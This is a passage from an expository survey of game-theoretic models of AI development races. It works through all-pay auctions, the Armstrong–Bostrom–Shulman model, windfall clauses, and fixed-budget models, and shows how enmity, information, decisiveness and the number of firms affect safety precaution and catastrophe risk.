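The follower is less careful than the leader because it has a gap to close. When contestants differ instead in how much they want the prize, the weaker contender, which wants it less, is more careful. If the prize is worth 200 to one and 100 to the other, average precaution is 0.5 for the one that wants it more and 0.75 for its rival, which takes full precaution half the time. Hillman and Riley use the fact that weaker contenders are discouraged to explain why so few groups compete for political favours, and why they spend so little relative to what they could win.

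When the prize is large, even a tiny head start has a big effect. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, studies a capped auction in which ties need not be settled by a fair coin. A rule that always favours one side works like a head start too small to measure. In Szech's solution, applied to the race at a prize of 400, the favoured contestant takes zero precaution 75 percent of the time and its rival takes full precaution 75 percent of the time. The average risk is 10 percent, half the risk when ties are settled by a fair coin.

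A contestant that is behind can no longer secure a share of the prize by going as fast as possible, because at best it draws level, and then it still loses. The model therefore predicts that both contestants drop all precaution only if they are exactly level, or if the outcome is random enough that a small disadvantage does not decide it.

### When a safety standard raises the risk

A regulator that sets a minimum level of precaution lowers the cap on bids. When the contestants are equal, this either reduces the average risk or leaves it unchanged. At a prize of 150, a minimum of 0.5 leads both contestants to take exactly 0.5, and the risk falls from 15 to 10 percent. At a prize of 100, the average risk stays at 10 percent because the contestants already averaged 0.5.

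Requiring a minimum level of precaution can increase risk when the contestants are unequal. Che and Gale show that a cap on lobbying can increase total spending, and suggest that limits on each firm's research spending could also raise the total and bring an innovation sooner. In the earlier example, where the contestants value the prize at 200 and 100, the average risk is 7.5 percent with no standard. If a regulator requires precaution of at least 0.55, both take exactly 0.55 and the risk rises to 9 percent. The standard stops the contestant who values the prize more from cutting precaution far enough to discourage its rival, which would otherwise give up half the time.

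In this example, any minimum between 0.5 and 0.625 raises the average risk. A stricter minimum lowers it, and a looser one leaves it unchanged. The increase also depends on settling ties by coin toss. If ties always went to the keener contestant, the same minimum of 0.55 would cut the risk to about 4 percent, because the other contestant would give up more than three quarters of the time.

Strict limits may also protect whoever is ahead. Otsubo (2012) ran an experiment on election spending in which the incumbent won ties. Tighter limits put the challenger at a greater disadvantage, as the theory predicted, but the results only partly supported its other predictions.

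### What one contestant's choice reveals

Suppose an observer knows that a race between two equals is an all-pay auction with the numbers above, but does not know the prize. If one contestant takes no precaution, the observer can infer that the prize is above 100, but not that it has reached 200, because at a prize of 150 each contestant also takes no precaution two thirds of the time.

A single careful choice rules out a prize above 200 but gives little other information about the prize's size. Precaution of 0.9 or more occurs 20 percent of the time when the prize is 50, 10 percent when it is 100 and 7 percent when it is 150. An observer could infer the prize from the average precaution over many similar races, because that average falls steadily as the prize grows.

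In 44 percent of races with a prize of 150, one contestant takes no precaution and the other takes at least 0.5. The two are identical in the model, and either could be the more cautious one in the next race, so an observer would be wrong to credit the difference to better values or better management.

With three contestants, such a difference need not be random. Suppose each contestant's speed can add at most 10 percentage points of risk and the prize is 250. In one equilibrium of the kind that Che and Gale describe for larger auctions, two contestants take zero precaution and the third, which could be any of them, takes full precaution. Each of the two racers expects to gain 125 from the prize, which is more than the 100 it expects to lose from the risk its own speed adds. If the third also raced, it would expect to gain only 83, which is less than 100, so it stays careful while the other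 two race.

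## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of 2013

Armstrong and colleagues keep the all-pay auction's rule that the fastest contestant always wins, but their contestants differ in skill. Later work on AI races often starts from their model. Gan, for example, cites it as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. That description is accurate, because contestants in the model cut precaution but give it up completely only in one limiting case.

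### The rules of the race

The model has n contestants. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. A contestant's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner builds the technology successfully with probability equal to its own s, and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The losers' precaution doesn't affect the danger, because they never finish building.

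The parameter μ sets how much capability matters compared with precaution. When μ is 1, the most capable contestant possible ties with the least capable one if the first takes full precaution and the second takes none. When μ is 0.1, a contestant can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by giving up a tenth of full precaution.

A contestant in the model values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a contestant does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. A firm can have e = 1 without hating its rivals, if it cares only about its profits and would earn nothing in second place or after a catastrophe.

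### When nobody knows anyone's capability

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that contestants do not know anyone's capability, including their own. They compare this to AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since every contestant knows equally little, they look for an equilibrium in which all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

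Suppose one contestant lowers its precaution by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because the cut changes the result only if the contestant would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and a wide spread of capabilities makes such a close finish unlikely. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains

se × ε/μ.

The contestant would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a catastrophe more likely by ε. The cut therefore loses

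ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

With two contestants and e = 1, precaution is 0.5 when μ is 1 and 0.05 when μ is 0.1. With five contestants, e = 1 and μ = 1, it is 0.2. The paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. By this formula, merging five contestants into two would raise precaution from 0.2 to 0.5 if capabilities stayed in the same range. The paper also recommends building trust to reduce enmity. With two contestants and μ = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 would raise precaution from 0.5 to 1.

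### When contestants know more

Now suppose each contestant knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. More capable contestants still have higher scores, so the most capable one always wins, and a contestant with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost, as before, gives

se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which precaution rises with capability. It appears because more capable rivals also take more precaution, which brings the scores closer together than the capabilities. A straight line solves the equation:

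s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two contestants and e = 1, each takes precaution equal to half its capability. Weak contestants take the least precaution, because they can win only against an equally weak opponent.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, e is 0.6 and the leader takes precaution of 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own precaution to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2. Losing is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader took any more precaution, the runner-up would overtake it. In general, the leader takes

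s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader is careful to the extent that its lead allows, much as some AI companies have tied safety pledges to having a lead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, work out that the runner-up's precaution is 1 − e times the leader's, so at e = 1 the runner-up takes none. This is a true corner solution, but it causes no catastrophe in the 2013 model because the runner-up loses. It still affects the danger indirectly, since the leader has to go fast enough to stay ahead of a rival that takes no precaution.

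Losers may also be dangerous if they run risky tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting the loser's precaution determine up to half of the overall safety. If two contestants know neither their own capability nor their rival's, e = 1, μ = 1, and the faster one always wins, then weighting both contestants' precaution equally lowers precaution from 0.5 to 0.25. This is because a contestant with e = 1 gets nothing when it loses, so it ignores the danger it would cause in that case.

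### Whether information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. Applied to two contestants, their formulas give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
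| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper's abstract also says that the danger rises as teams know more about each other, which is only partly true. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. The paper notes that public information can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

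The paper explains why secrecy is safer when μ is large. If contestants know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when its capability is low, which means every contestant's capability is low. The chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. If everything is public, a leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of a close second falls only as 1/μ. Extra contestants can therefore reduce the risk under secrecy. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two contestants to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, although at μ = 1 it raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

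Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the comparison between private and public information also depends on the fastest contestant always winning. They study two states and replace that rule with a logistic one, in which a lead of size d wins with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ).

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6. In less decisive races, states have less incentive to cut precaution when the contest is close, while states that discover a wide gap still compete less. As m grows without limit, their results approach those of the 2013 model, which gives almost the same risk for private and public information in this example, about 49.5 percent.

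Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use historical cases to illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because they show how fast governments moved but give little evidence of how much precaution they gave up.

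Another limitation is that contestants in the 2013 model choose their level of precaution only once. A real developer might learn partway through that its work was more dangerous than expected and become more careful. The model therefore excludes the possibility that information about one's own progress could reduce the risk.

### Why precaution does not reach zero

In the no-information case, the gain from winning is se, so it shrinks as contestants cut precaution. At e = 1, winning is worth 0.5 when everyone's precaution is 0.5, but only 0.05 when everyone's precaution is 0.05. The expected loss from a further cut stays at 1/n per unit. Eventually the gain falls to match that loss, and contestants stop cutting.

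If nobody took any precaution, the winner would be certain to cause a catastrophe and everyone would get 0. Any contestant could do better by taking a little precaution, since it might still win through greater capability and would then have some chance of avoiding catastrophe. Zero precaution is therefore never an equilibrium when μ is above zero and contestants do not know anyone's capability, including their own. When each contestant knows only its own capability, it takes no precaution only if it has no capability, in which case it cannot win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes no precaution only if it is exactly tied for the lead.

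At ordinary values, contestants can reach full precaution rather than zero precaution. With no information, two contestants with e = 1 take full precaution whenever μ is 2 or more. With public information, a leader takes full precaution whenever it is ahead by at least e.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post from 2018, derives a general condition for two contestants that helps explain the result. A contestant should shift resources from safety to speed only if

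(proportional fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the proportional loss it expects if its rival wins instead. In the 2013 model, cutting precaution from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers the winner's chance of success by 2 percent, while cutting it from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers that chance by 20 percent. Equal cuts become proportionally more expensive as precaution falls.

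The condition can also favour slowing down. If e is 0.5 and a rival takes precaution of 0.9, the rival's victory is worth 0.45 to a contestant. A contestant whose own precaution is 0.4 values its own victory at 0.4, so it would rather lose.

The linear race had a similar brake when a catastrophe destroyed the prize, but there a large enough prize could still take precaution to zero. The brake is stronger in the 2013 model because a winner with no precaution is certain to cause a catastrophe. A worked variant shows how much depends on this. Let the winner cause a catastrophe with probability h(1 − s), so that h is the risk when it takes no precaution. With no information about capabilities, zero precaution is now an equilibrium whenever

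μ ≤ en(1 − h)/h.

With two contestants, e = 1 and h = 0.2, contestants take no precaution when μ is 8 or less. At μ = 1, the original model gives a precaution level of 0.5, but here both contestants take none. The risk is still lower, at 20 percent instead of 50 percent, because the technology is less dangerous. The original model predicts partial precaution at μ = 1 only because it assumes that taking no precaution makes disaster certain.

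### The jump when everyone is equally capable

In the original model, precaution approaches zero as μ does. At μ = 0 every contestant has the same capability, so whoever takes the least precaution wins.

Suppose two contestants both take full precaution and e is only 0.01. Each has an expected payoff of 0.995, the average of 1 for its own success and 0.99 for its rival's. A contestant that cuts its precaution very slightly wins for certain and raises its expected payoff to almost 1. As in the all-pay auction, they undercut each other until both reach zero. Neither can then prevent a catastrophe by being careful, because the other would win and cause one.

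If enmity (e) is 0, no contestant gains by taking less precaution than its rivals, and full precaution is at least as good as any other choice whatever the others do. Other shared levels of precaution are also stable, because a contestant that raises its precaution alone only lets a less careful rival win. So when capabilities are equal, any positive enmity lowers precaution from 1 to 0.

In the all-pay auction, some precaution remained at smaller prizes because a contestant that gave up on winning could still remove half the danger. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precaution counts, so a contestant has no reason to give up, since doing so would remove none of the danger.

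With a small positive μ, precaution falls steeply as enmity (e) rises, instead of dropping all at once. When μ is 0.01 and two contestants know neither their own capability nor each other's, they take full precaution up to e = 0.005, half precaution at e = 0.01, precaution of 0.05 at e = 0.1 and precaution of 0.005 at e = 1. Even friendly contestants would run a high risk in such a race, though they would run none if their enmity were slightly lower.

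*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes this kind of undercutting to a sudden jump in the payoffs when one contestant edges ahead of the other. The post points out that the 2013 model has such a jump, and that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities smooths it.

Randomness in who wins smooths it as well. Take two contestants of equal capability under Emery-Xu and colleagues' logistic rule. A small cut of ε then raises the chance of winning by mε/4 and costs ε/2 in added danger, so the equilibrium is

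s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1.

At m = 6, both contestants take full precaution up to e = 1/3, and their precaution then falls gradually to 1/3 at e = 1. The sudden jump in precaution as enmity changes therefore requires contestants with equal capabilities and a race in which even the smallest lead decides the winner.

A reader who commented on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argued that such cliffs mostly do not exist in reality, because nobody knows who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The reader concluded that letting developers know a little more about each other is probably not a problem. Another reader doubted that a single final prize is the main incentive, and suggested a game of hundreds of rounds in which investing in capabilities brings money and power every round. Contestants would then have a reason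 to go faster even if they never expected to finish first.

### What the model holds fixed

Every contestant values a catastrophe at 0, whatever it destroys. The model therefore has no separate setting for how bad a catastrophe is, and its severity can enter only through enmity. In the terms used for the earlier races, the prize B is the difference in value between a contestant's own success and a rival's, and the shared loss L is the difference between a rival's success and a catastrophe. On the model's scale these add up to 1, so

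e = B/(B + L).

If the loss equals the prize, e is 0.5, and if the loss is nine times the prize, e is 0.1. With two contestants, no information and μ = 0.1, precaution is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A worse catastrophe makes contestants more careful, but in this model the loss cannot change while enmity stays the same.

However large the prize is, e cannot exceed 1 in the model, so precaution in the no-information case never falls below μ/n. For two contestants with μ = 1, that minimum is 0.5. The paper mentions that e could exceed 1 for contestants who would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success, but it excludes that case.

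### Pledging part of the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the model to study a pledge that would reduce enmity. Under a windfall clause, firms commit to donate a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The firms may value these donations less than their own profits. Donation enmity, written w here, measures how bad a firm considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe).

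The pledge reduces what a firm gains by winning itself, since winners and losers value the donated part equally. Firms then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If they pledge everything, and donations are at all better than a catastrophe, this is zero and they take full precaution.

Firms would still need a reason to sign. Before they know their capabilities, they gain from pledging everything if 1 − w is more than they expect from the race without a clause. Two firms with μ = 2 and e = 0.5 that will learn each other's capabilities once the race begins would gain for w up to about 0.4. Firms give up less by signing when the race is more dangerous. At μ = 0.1 and e = 1, each firm expects less than 0.02 from racing, so it would sign even if it considered the donation 98 percent as bad as a catastrophe.

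A leader that knows it is ahead may also want to sign, and it need not pledge everything. Suppose its lead is 0.25 and e is 0.5. Without a clause, it takes precaution of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If w is 0.4, pledging 62.5 percent lowers effective enmity to 0.25, which is just low enough for the leader to take full precaution. It is then certain to succeed, and its payoff after the donation is 0.75. But a leader that was already taking full precaution gains nothing by signing, and it loses if it values the donation less than its own profits.

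These results assume that the clause applies only if every competitor signs, and that the winner honours it. A firm that has won such a race may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, as the report acknowledges. The result for partial pledges also depends on firms having different capabilities. A pledge of 99 percent still leaves some enmity, and in the 2013 model any enmity reduces precaution to zero if all firms are equally capable and the fastest always wins.

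## Models that split limited resources between speed and safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the 2013 model's trade-off, in which a state loses one unit of performance for each unit of precaution it takes, but they let luck affect who wins. Luck matters less as the decisiveness m increases. They hold each state's total resources fixed because they think these races are too short for a state to raise its military budget much.

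### What decisiveness does to risk

Suppose neither of two states knows any capability, including its own. Capabilities lie between 0 and μ, enmity is e, and both states take precaution s. Cutting precaution slightly raises a state's chance of winning, per unit, by

[F(μ) − F(0)]/μ.

The term in brackets is the probability that a rival's capability still lies between 0 and μ after luck shifts it up or down. It approaches 1 as luck disappears. Winning instead of losing is worth se, as in the 2013 model, and each unit cut costs 1/2 in added danger. The gain and the cost balance at

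s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, precaution is full at m = 2 and falls to 0.75 at m = 4, 0.65 at m = 6 and 0.54 at m = 20. As m grows without limit, precaution approaches 0.5, the value in the 2013 model. Greater decisiveness therefore makes the race more dangerous, but the risk of disaster stays below 50 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, wherever there is any risk, it rises with decisiveness both in this case and when each state knows only its own capability. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one that approaches a lottery. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises steeply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m passes 20.

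Precaution never reaches zero in their model as long as luck plays any part, because, as in the 2013 model, a winner with no precaution is certain to cause a disaster. They write that a highly decisive race can become "maximally dangerous" even at low enmity, but this does not mean disaster is certain. For the range of capabilities in that example, their formulas give a 76 percent risk of disaster when capabilities are public, enmity is 1, the faster state always wins and only the winner's precaution counts.

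### When a reckless winner can still succeed

That protection disappears if a contestant can drop all precaution and still probably avoid a catastrophe. As a worked example, take two equally capable contestants with e = 1, and let a winner with no precaution cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time instead of always. Their equilibrium precaution is then

s = 2/m − 4, kept between 0 and 1.

Both contestants take full precaution up to m = 0.4 and none from m = 0.5 upwards. At m = 0.5, a contestant who takes no precaution beats a rival who takes full precaution only 62 percent of the time, so the race is still far from winner-take-all. If recklessness made disaster certain, both would take full precaution up to m = 2.

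Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that an unrestrained technology might be safe. Each contestant chooses how powerful to let its technology be. If the most powerful technology chosen exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the contestants compete for a prize under the ratio form, in which an exponent sets how decisive the contest is. In this model, restraint makes a contestant's technology less powerful but requires no spending.

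Polborn finds that above some level of decisiveness every contestant drops all restraint, however small the prize is compared with the loss. For example, suppose a technology with a power of 1 is completely safe, and the probability of catastrophe rises linearly to 20 percent at the maximum power of 2. Two contestants value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. In the most careful equilibrium, both stay at 1 until the exponent that measures decisiveness reaches 8.4, then gradually increase their power to 2 as the exponent rises to 21. With an exponent of 21, a contestant whose technology is 10 percent more powerful than its rival's wins 88 percent of the time.

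Zero restraint is also an equilibrium at every lower level of decisiveness in Polborn's model. If one contestant has dropped all restraint, another who is careful only becomes less likely to win, without reducing the danger. Polborn mentions an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in such games would naturally settle on the best available equilibrium. But even in that equilibrium, the others match the recklessness of whoever wants the prize most, because holding back would lower their chances of winning without making anyone safer.

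### Firms with a fixed budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of finishing first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's AGI.

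In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, a seminar version of the work, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) model a race in which firms finish at random times and the probability of catastrophe depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner collects a prize.

The following worked example uses simple formulas that fit this description. They are not necessarily the ones in the paper.

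- A firm's chance of finishing in any short period is proportional to its spending on speed.
- The probability that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget that it spent on speed.
- The prize is 300, and a catastrophe costs each firm 200.
- Firms share a fixed total budget equally and discount the future at 5 percent a year. If they spent the whole budget on speed, the first would finish after two years on average.

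| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff once somebody finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 218 |
| 2 | 26% | 60 |
| 3 | 29% | 13 |
| 4 | 31% | −9 |
| 5 | 32% | −22 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their model that when the same budget is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. They also find that above a critical market size, which lies between three and four firms in their example, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

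Firms still race because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. With four firms in the example, each expects to lose 9 once somebody finishes. If one withdrew and took its budget with it, its expected loss would be 58, because it would still face the danger from the other three and could no longer win the prize. (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds racing at negative expected value in a model where firms choose when to deploy.)

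UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why firms might support rules that bind the whole industry. The model shows that such behaviour can be consistent, but not that these companies expect AGI to leave them worse off. A company that expected to gain from AGI could also want a rule that slowed its rivals.

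Larger budgets reduce risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and increase it when the number is above. In the example, doubling every budget lowers the risk from 25.7 to 24.7 percent with two firms but raises it from 31.7 to 32.0 percent with five. A firm speeds up to end the race with its own victory, so it has less reason to speed up when the continuing race is worth more to it. Larger budgets bring the end of the race closer, which makes the continuing race worth more to firms that expect to gain from its outcome and less to firms that expect to lose. A regulator that restricted computing power in a market with few firms would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous when it arrived.

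The number of firms affects a firm's incentives in other ways. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that a firm with more rivals has less influence on who wins and fewer resources, which weakens its incentive to race. But a firm suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. They find that, on net, adding rivals makes the technology arrive sooner and catastrophe more likely. If the contestants are countries, they also race to stop a rival from winning.

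No firm in the example gives up safety completely, because a firm that spent everything on speed would be certain to cause a catastrophe if it won. The share spent on speed stays below 37.5 percent, even with unlimited budgets and any number of firms. If the risk were only a fifth of the speed share, a winner that had spent everything on speed would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time. A single firm would then spend 46 percent of its budget on speed, while two or more would spend all of it. Expected payoffs would be positive with up to five firms and zero with six. Firms can therefore abandon safety in a race that they expect to benefit from, or keep most of their safety spending in one that they expect to leave them worse off.

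### The 8.3 percent hurdle

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. The benefit of slowing down is the hazard that one more month of delay removes. Laboratories racing at a moderate speed stop where this benefit equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols have these meanings and baseline values:

- N is the number of laboratories, which is 3.
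- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. It measures how much a laboratory prefers to have its payoff sooner.
- κ is the decisiveness of the contest, 0.075 per month. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, which is 0.5.

This gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3 percent a month. A laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month of delay by all three laboratories would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

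One laboratory's choice gives the same figure. Suppose each of three laboratories is worth 100 without the prize, and the prize is worth 300. When all three are equally likely to win, each has an expected value of 100 plus a third of 300, or 200. Arriving a month earlier than planned raises a laboratory's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, which is 1.67 percentage points. That increase is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of the laboratory's expected value. Receiving the payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

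Each of the three laboratories produces a third of the industry's hazard, so a month of delay by one removes only a third as much hazard as a month of delay by all three. A month of delay by all three would therefore have to remove 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent, before any one laboratory would delay alone. Under a common rule, no laboratory can gain a lead by speeding up, and the industry counts the whole hazard. It would accept a month of delay that removed only 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much.

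### Why small changes reach the limit

Laboratories in the model slow down until the benefit of another month of delay has fallen to the hurdle. Gan's results for different hurdles can be put in order:

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| Two laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
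| Baseline, three laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest 9 percent more decisive | 8.9 | 75% | 79% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6 | 95%, the limit | 81% |
| Five laboratories | 12.5 | 95%, the limit | 81% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95%, the limit | 81% |

The benefit of delay rises steeply while research is low, then levels off. Above 50 percent research, the benefit rises so slowly that laboratories have to increase research a great deal before it matches a slightly higher hurdle. The dates and risks that Gan reports imply a benefit of about 9.2 percent a month at the 95 percent limit, so raising decisiveness by about an eighth would be enough to take research from 50 percent to the limit.

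The share that laboratories choose still changes gradually, taking every value between 50 and 95 percent as decisiveness rises through that eighth. Doubling the decisiveness or adding a laboratory skips these intermediate values, which makes the change look like a jump.

Reaching the limit also matters less for safety than you would expect from the figures for research, because laboratories have already given up most of the safety they could have had. Going from the common rule to 50 percent research raises the risk by 69 percentage points. Going from 50 to 95 percent raises it by another 6 points and shortens the period of rapid progress from 18 to 14.6 months.

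The effect of adding laboratories depends heavily on whether each one adds to the total hazard. In the baseline, an extra laboratory leaves the total hazard at a given speed unchanged, so each laboratory's share shrinks. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's alternative formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Research would then peak at 50 percent with three laboratories, and none of these markets would reach the limit. Total risk would still rise with the number of laboratories, because there would be more sources of danger.

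Polborn also finds that extra rivals can reduce recklessness, because a small gain in power is less likely to change who wins when there are more contestants. When the prize is small compared with the loss, the danger is greatest with two contestants. Industry consolidation could therefore reduce the danger in the budget model but increase it in Polborn's.

### The safety share and the opposite corner

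Safety research stays fixed at 5 percent of each laboratory's computing power in all the results in the table. Customers get what is left after research and safety, which is 45 percent in the baseline, so a laboratory can speed up only by serving customers less. Fixing the safety share keeps the model simple, but it removes the choice between speed and safety work that a developer with a limited budget would face.

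Gan points out that a laboratory free to choose its safety share would move all the computing power it uses for customers to safety research, because serving customers adds nothing to its payoff in the model. This is also a corner solution, at the opposite extreme from zero safety work. Because the model leaves out revenue from customers, this result is no better than zero safety work as a forecast of what companies will do.

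Gan tests the assumption by imposing higher safety shares on every laboratory:

| Safety share | Racing laboratories' research | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75%, the limit | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Extra safety research lowers the benefit of slowing down, so the laboratories race faster and lose part of the reduction in risk. When 25 percent of computing power goes to safety, they spend all the rest on other research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk by less than a third, while keeping it at 5 percent and adopting a common rule on speed cuts the risk by more than nine tenths.

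Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If laboratories learned 25 percent more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivity levels Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

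If safety research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the benefit of delay doesn't reach the hurdle at any speed, so the laboratories go to the 95 percent limit and the risk is 89 percent. If it is half as productive, Gan's search finds no equilibrium in which all laboratories choose the same share.

### Can anyone measure decisiveness?

A reliable estimate of decisiveness would be valuable because so much depends on it, but Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. They suggest that a state probably believes a race is decisive if it expects rapid progress or is confident about the main technical questions.

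Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long it would take to build a bomb. It then increased funding until the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, cost 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. It carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

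This sequence fits the theory, but other explanations fit it too. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which raised enmity and the value of winning at about the same time. A government that becomes confident a weapon will work has reason to spend more on it even without a rival. The scientists' further calculations also made ignition look improbable, so the test is weak evidence that they had given up precaution.

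Gan fits the decisiveness parameter κ to an assumed 50 percent research share rather than measuring it. The fit determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of industry value, so if that share were half as large, κ would have to be twice as large to produce the same race.

The resulting κ of 0.075 is large enough that the delays full precaution requires would greatly reduce a laboratory's chance of winning. A laboratory that adopted the common-rule speed while its rivals kept racing would arrive about 51 months after them, and each rival would be 46 times as likely as that laboratory to win the prize.

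The estimate also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent at 50 percent research. The formula then gives a κ of about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5. The same observed race could come from a fierce contest over a very dangerous technology or a mild contest over a less dangerous one.

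Even if everyone agreed on the danger, a measurement of κ would have to be precise. Gan's method gives a κ of 0.061 for laboratories that devote 25 percent of their computing power to research and 0.082 for those that devote 75 percent. An error of 15 percent in either direction could therefore separate a fairly slow race from one close to the limit.

In some cases, such as when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. At a risk of 10 percent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that laboratories would face with no contest. They would go past 50 percent even without a prize for speed, because they are impatient and neglect the hazard they impose on others. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a race at full speed, which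 should be more dangerous than average, but they are close enough to the 11.8 percent limit to make this case relevant.

The fit also fails if the period of rapid progress would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period are between 9 and 18 months, so the model cannot reproduce the assumed race for some of them. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, laboratories go to the 95 percent limit if the period lasts 9 or 12 months, and choose 33 percent if it lasts 36 months.

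Also, no value of κ fits if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from dangerous systems in use rather than from training new ones, or if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent.

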